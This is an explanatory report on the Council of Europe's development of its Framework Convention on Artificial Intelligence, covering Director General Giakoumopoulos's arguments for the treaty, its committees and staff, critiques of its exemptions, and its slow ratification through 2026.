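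DG I's early work on AI also covered the courts. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), which has its secretariat in DG I, adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. By March 2024 CEPEJ had also published a preliminary note on generative AI for judges and other justice professionals, which Giakoumopoulos summarised in his Paris speech that month. The note explains what they can expect from tools such as ChatGPT and advises them to stay in charge of the decision, to read the tool's suggestions critically and, in some situations, not to use it at all.

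The directorate's experience with treaties probably mattered more, because governments were considering binding law. In 2019 the Council of Europe had two conventions that applied directly to new technologies. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 64 parties, many of them outside Europe, and 55 countries had ratified the original data protection treaty, Convention 108. Both treaties were drafted in Strasbourg and had attracted governments from other continents.

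### From a study to a treaty

The Committee of Ministers set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in 2019. After broad consultation, it was to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, in the wording quoted by Secretary General Pejčinović Burić.

The speech that opened CAHAI's first meeting, the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*, gives the reasoning. The speaker said that there had been four or five ethical charters on AI worldwide in 2006 and that there were now nearly two hundred, but that all of them were self-regulation and left some problems unaddressed. The speaker argued that common legal rules could help innovation, because one framework for Europe would be clearer than many small ones and people would trust AI more. Whether to have a treaty was still undecided, and the speaker put that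 question to the committee, along with how ambitious the rules should be and how to check compliance.

In 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly called for "strong and swift action" and said that self-regulation had not protected human rights well enough, according to the timeline in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that followed the work closely. In September 2020 the Committee of Ministers approved CAHAI's progress report and asked for a feasibility study. CAHAI agreed its final recommendations unanimously in December 2021, and its mandate ended.

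Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. On 30 June the ministers' deputies told it to proceed "speedily" with a binding treaty that would focus on general common principles, be "conducive to innovation" and be open to non-member states. This instruction settled much about the treaty before drafting had properly begun, because a treaty of general principles that the United States might sign was never going to be as detailed as the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

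CAI examined a first draft that September. After its January 2023 meeting, it released a "zero draft" that the chair and the Secretariat had prepared, noting that the text did not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations. The chair and the Secretariat published a consolidated draft on 7 July 2023.

At the Reykjavik summit in May 2023, governments committed to finishing the convention as a priority. This gave political backing and urgency to negotiations that CAI had begun a year earlier. The committee held its last negotiating meeting in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Assembly for an opinion on 20 March and adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May.

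The Framework Convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. Governments that join must assess and reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider a ban or moratorium on uses that may be incompatible with human rights. They must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that victims of human rights violations have a legal remedy. They must also set up independent oversight. The participating governments will meet in a Conference of the Parties to follow up on how they apply the treaty.

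According to the Council of Europe, the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Giakoumopoulos had left five weeks earlier. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists ten signatories that day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

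### Who ran the digital work

Giakoumopoulos had a director, a department head and several unit heads working under him on artificial intelligence. *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (Council of Europe, 2023) is the organisation chart for his last full year in charge. Another chart followed five months later (Council of Europe, 2024), and two later charts show the directorate under Gianluca Esposito (Council of Europe, 2025; Council of Europe, 2026).

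| Chart | Directorate and director | Department and head | Main digital and media units and their heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Information Society – Action against Crime, H. Juncher | Information Society, P. Penninckx | Digital Development, K. Bartholin; Data Protection, I. Servoz-Gallucci; Media and Internet Governance, A. Chisca; Co-operation on Freedom of Expression, A. Abdiu |
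| February 2024 | Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, H. Juncher | Digital Development and Governance, P. Penninckx | Digital Development, K. Bartholin; Data Protection, A. Ovcearenco |
| February 2025 | Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, H. Juncher | Digital Governance and Sport, M. Kloth | Digital Development, A. Ovcearenco; Data Protection, K. Bartholin |
| June 2026 | Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, H. Juncher | Digital Governance and Sport, M. Kloth | Digital Development, A. Ovcearenco; Data Protection, K. Bartholin |

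The digital department most likely reported to Hanne Juncher throughout. In 2023, both her directorate and the department had "Information Society" in their titles. From 2024, one of the other two directorates dealt with human rights and the other with social rights, health and the environment, neither of which obviously includes digital governance.

None of these units has AI in its title. Digital Development is the most likely to have served CAI, since the Council of Europe later grouped "digital development, artificial intelligence and data protection" as a single field of work in an April 2026 job advertisement (Council of Europe, 2026). The advertisement was for the head of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Division, which is part of the Digital Governance and Sport Department and serves both the AI committee and the committee for Convention 108. The June 2026 chart still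 shows data protection and digital development as separate units, so the organisation may have been merging them at the time.

The units for media and freedom of expression disappeared from DG I's organisation chart between September 2023 and February 2024, while Digital Development stayed. If Schneider is right that AI grew out of the media work, AI stayed in the directorate after that work had apparently moved elsewhere.

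Giakoumopoulos's departure did not interrupt the work much. Juncher stayed on as director, and in November 2024 she gave the keynote at a policy summit on AI. In *Sommet politique sur l'IA 2024*, Juncher (2024) set out the treaty's background, content and next steps.

### What Giakoumopoulos said about AI

His recorded statements on AI are few and mostly short. In September 2021 he told the Consulate-General of Japan in Strasbourg that the challenges of modern technologies, including AI and biotechnology, were "very high on our agenda", and he mentioned climate change in the same sentence. He also listed the governance of AI among the fields where Japan was an essential partner, along with data protection, migration, terrorism and several others. Any official in his position might have said the same. Japan took part in the CAI's negotiations and signed the treaty on 11 February 2025, but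 the interview is not evidence that he had much to do with either.

The media ministers' conference he had helped to close that June was called "Artificial intelligence – Intelligent politics", according to the Council of Europe. The conference page links to a recording but has no written text of his remarks.

He first made a proper argument in Paris on 11 March 2024, while CAI was holding its final negotiating meeting. He began with the non-binding recommendations on AI from UNESCO and the OECD, which he called key steps in raising awareness and in regulating the most sensitive aspects of AI worldwide. But he thought ethical norms and market regulation alone would not be enough to protect people against abuse and misuse. He also thought national and even regional laws risked protecting people's human rights unevenly from place to place. He therefore argued that the world needed a binding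 global legal framework.

The 46 member states were negotiating the text with the European Union and eleven other states, from Argentina to Uruguay, and about 70 non-governmental organisations and private-sector representatives were also involved. He said this would help to make the result "solid and balanced".

### How well his case holds up

The part about ethics is the easiest to accept, because a person whom an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit cannot enforce an ethical charter in court. This point was hardly new in 2024, since it had been made years earlier in the CAHAI opening speech and by the Assembly.

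It is much less clear that the treaty prevents fragmentation. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other measures" that meet its aims. Critics had anticipated this. The news outlet Euractiv reported in January 2024, in an article that CAIDP lists, that the EU was preparing to resist a carve-out for the private sector.

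Three signatories have since filed differing declarations about companies, which Overheid.nl reproduces. Norway undertook to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act. The EU's declaration is awkward for Giakoumopoulos's argument that neither regional laws nor market rules would be enough, because the AI Act is a regional law that regulates a market. One could answer that the treaty still gives these different laws a common minimum and adds duties for public authorities, but the minimum for companies is loose.

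Schneider's aim was more modest than Giakoumopoulos's and closer to what the treaty can deliver. He did not expect full harmonisation. At the June 2024 panel, he compared AI to engines, which no single law governs everywhere. Aviation rules are similar enough for a plane to land almost anywhere, but the British drive on the left and parts of the German motorway network have no speed limit. He thought AI rules would also vary with context and culture, but that governments would need to make them work together more than engine rules because software and data cross borders so easily.

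National security drew stronger objections. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and it leaves out national defence altogether. In September 2023 civil society groups warned that such exemptions could help authoritarian governments. They proposed either leaving national security out of the text or allowing it only as a ground for restricting rights, with any restriction set by law, necessary and proportionate. Under the second option a government would have to justify each restriction, whereas under an exemption it does not have to apply the treaty's provisions to those activities at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also voiced concern about the draft's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions. CAIDP dates that assessment to 11 March 2024, the day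 of the Paris speech.

The groups' limited role in the negotiations complicates what Giakoumopoulos said about balance. In January 2023 CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected that CAI had excluded them from the drafting group. They could still follow the work as observers and comment on drafts, which gave them some involvement, but much less than being present when delegations settled the wording.

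Defenders of the treaty reply that many different governments had to agree on it. The Council of Europe's announcement of the adoption, reproduced by CAIDP, says that the choice of methods for companies was "necessary because of the differences in legal systems around the world". It also stresses that the exempt security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Mario Hernández Ramos, who now chairs the Council of Europe's AI work, presented the treaty at a later session, summarised by Digital Watch, and described the difficulty of combining detailed rules with consensus among 64 diverse countries. The outcome was a set of general principles, with minimal obligations concerning the private sector.

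This reply convincingly explains why the text is weak. A stricter treaty might well have lost the United States and others, and then done little for the global protection that Giakoumopoulos wanted. But the reply doesn't answer the critics' main point. Someone harmed by a company's AI system in a country that takes a relaxed view of "other measures" may be no better protected than before, and the security exemption covers some of the uses of AI that people have most reason to fear.

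### CDNET and the treaty today

CAI also produced HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAI's mandate ran until the end of 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over on 1 January 2026. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give CDNET until the end of 2027 to add practical guidance to HUDERIA, study trends in the use of AI and write a strategy on emerging technologies. Until the Conference of the Parties exists, CDNET also looks after the treaty and promotes signatures and ratifications.

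CDNET held its first meeting in Strasbourg in April 2026. Members elected Hernández Ramos, from Spain, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Esposito opened the meeting as Director General and urged everyone to work towards early entry into force. The members had yet to decide whether to cover only AI or also other technologies, such as quantum computing and neurotechnology. They admitted 34 organisations as observers, including CAIDP and Global Partners Digital, which had complained about their exclusion three years earlier. A second meeting was scheduled for October, and the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists a third for April 2027.

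The treaty is not in force. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that 16 countries and the EU signed it in its first year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania followed between December 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total to 21. Only five of the eleven non-member states that Giakoumopoulos listed in Paris have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the signatories include all G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed in their own names and are presumably counted through the EU.

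The EU is still the only signatory to have ratified, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Fifteen member states have signed, none of them in the EU. Moldova is the only one of the fifteen named in the draft report of the April meeting as working to speed up its ratification. Canada and Israel said they were doing the same, but they are not members, so only one of them could count towards the four.
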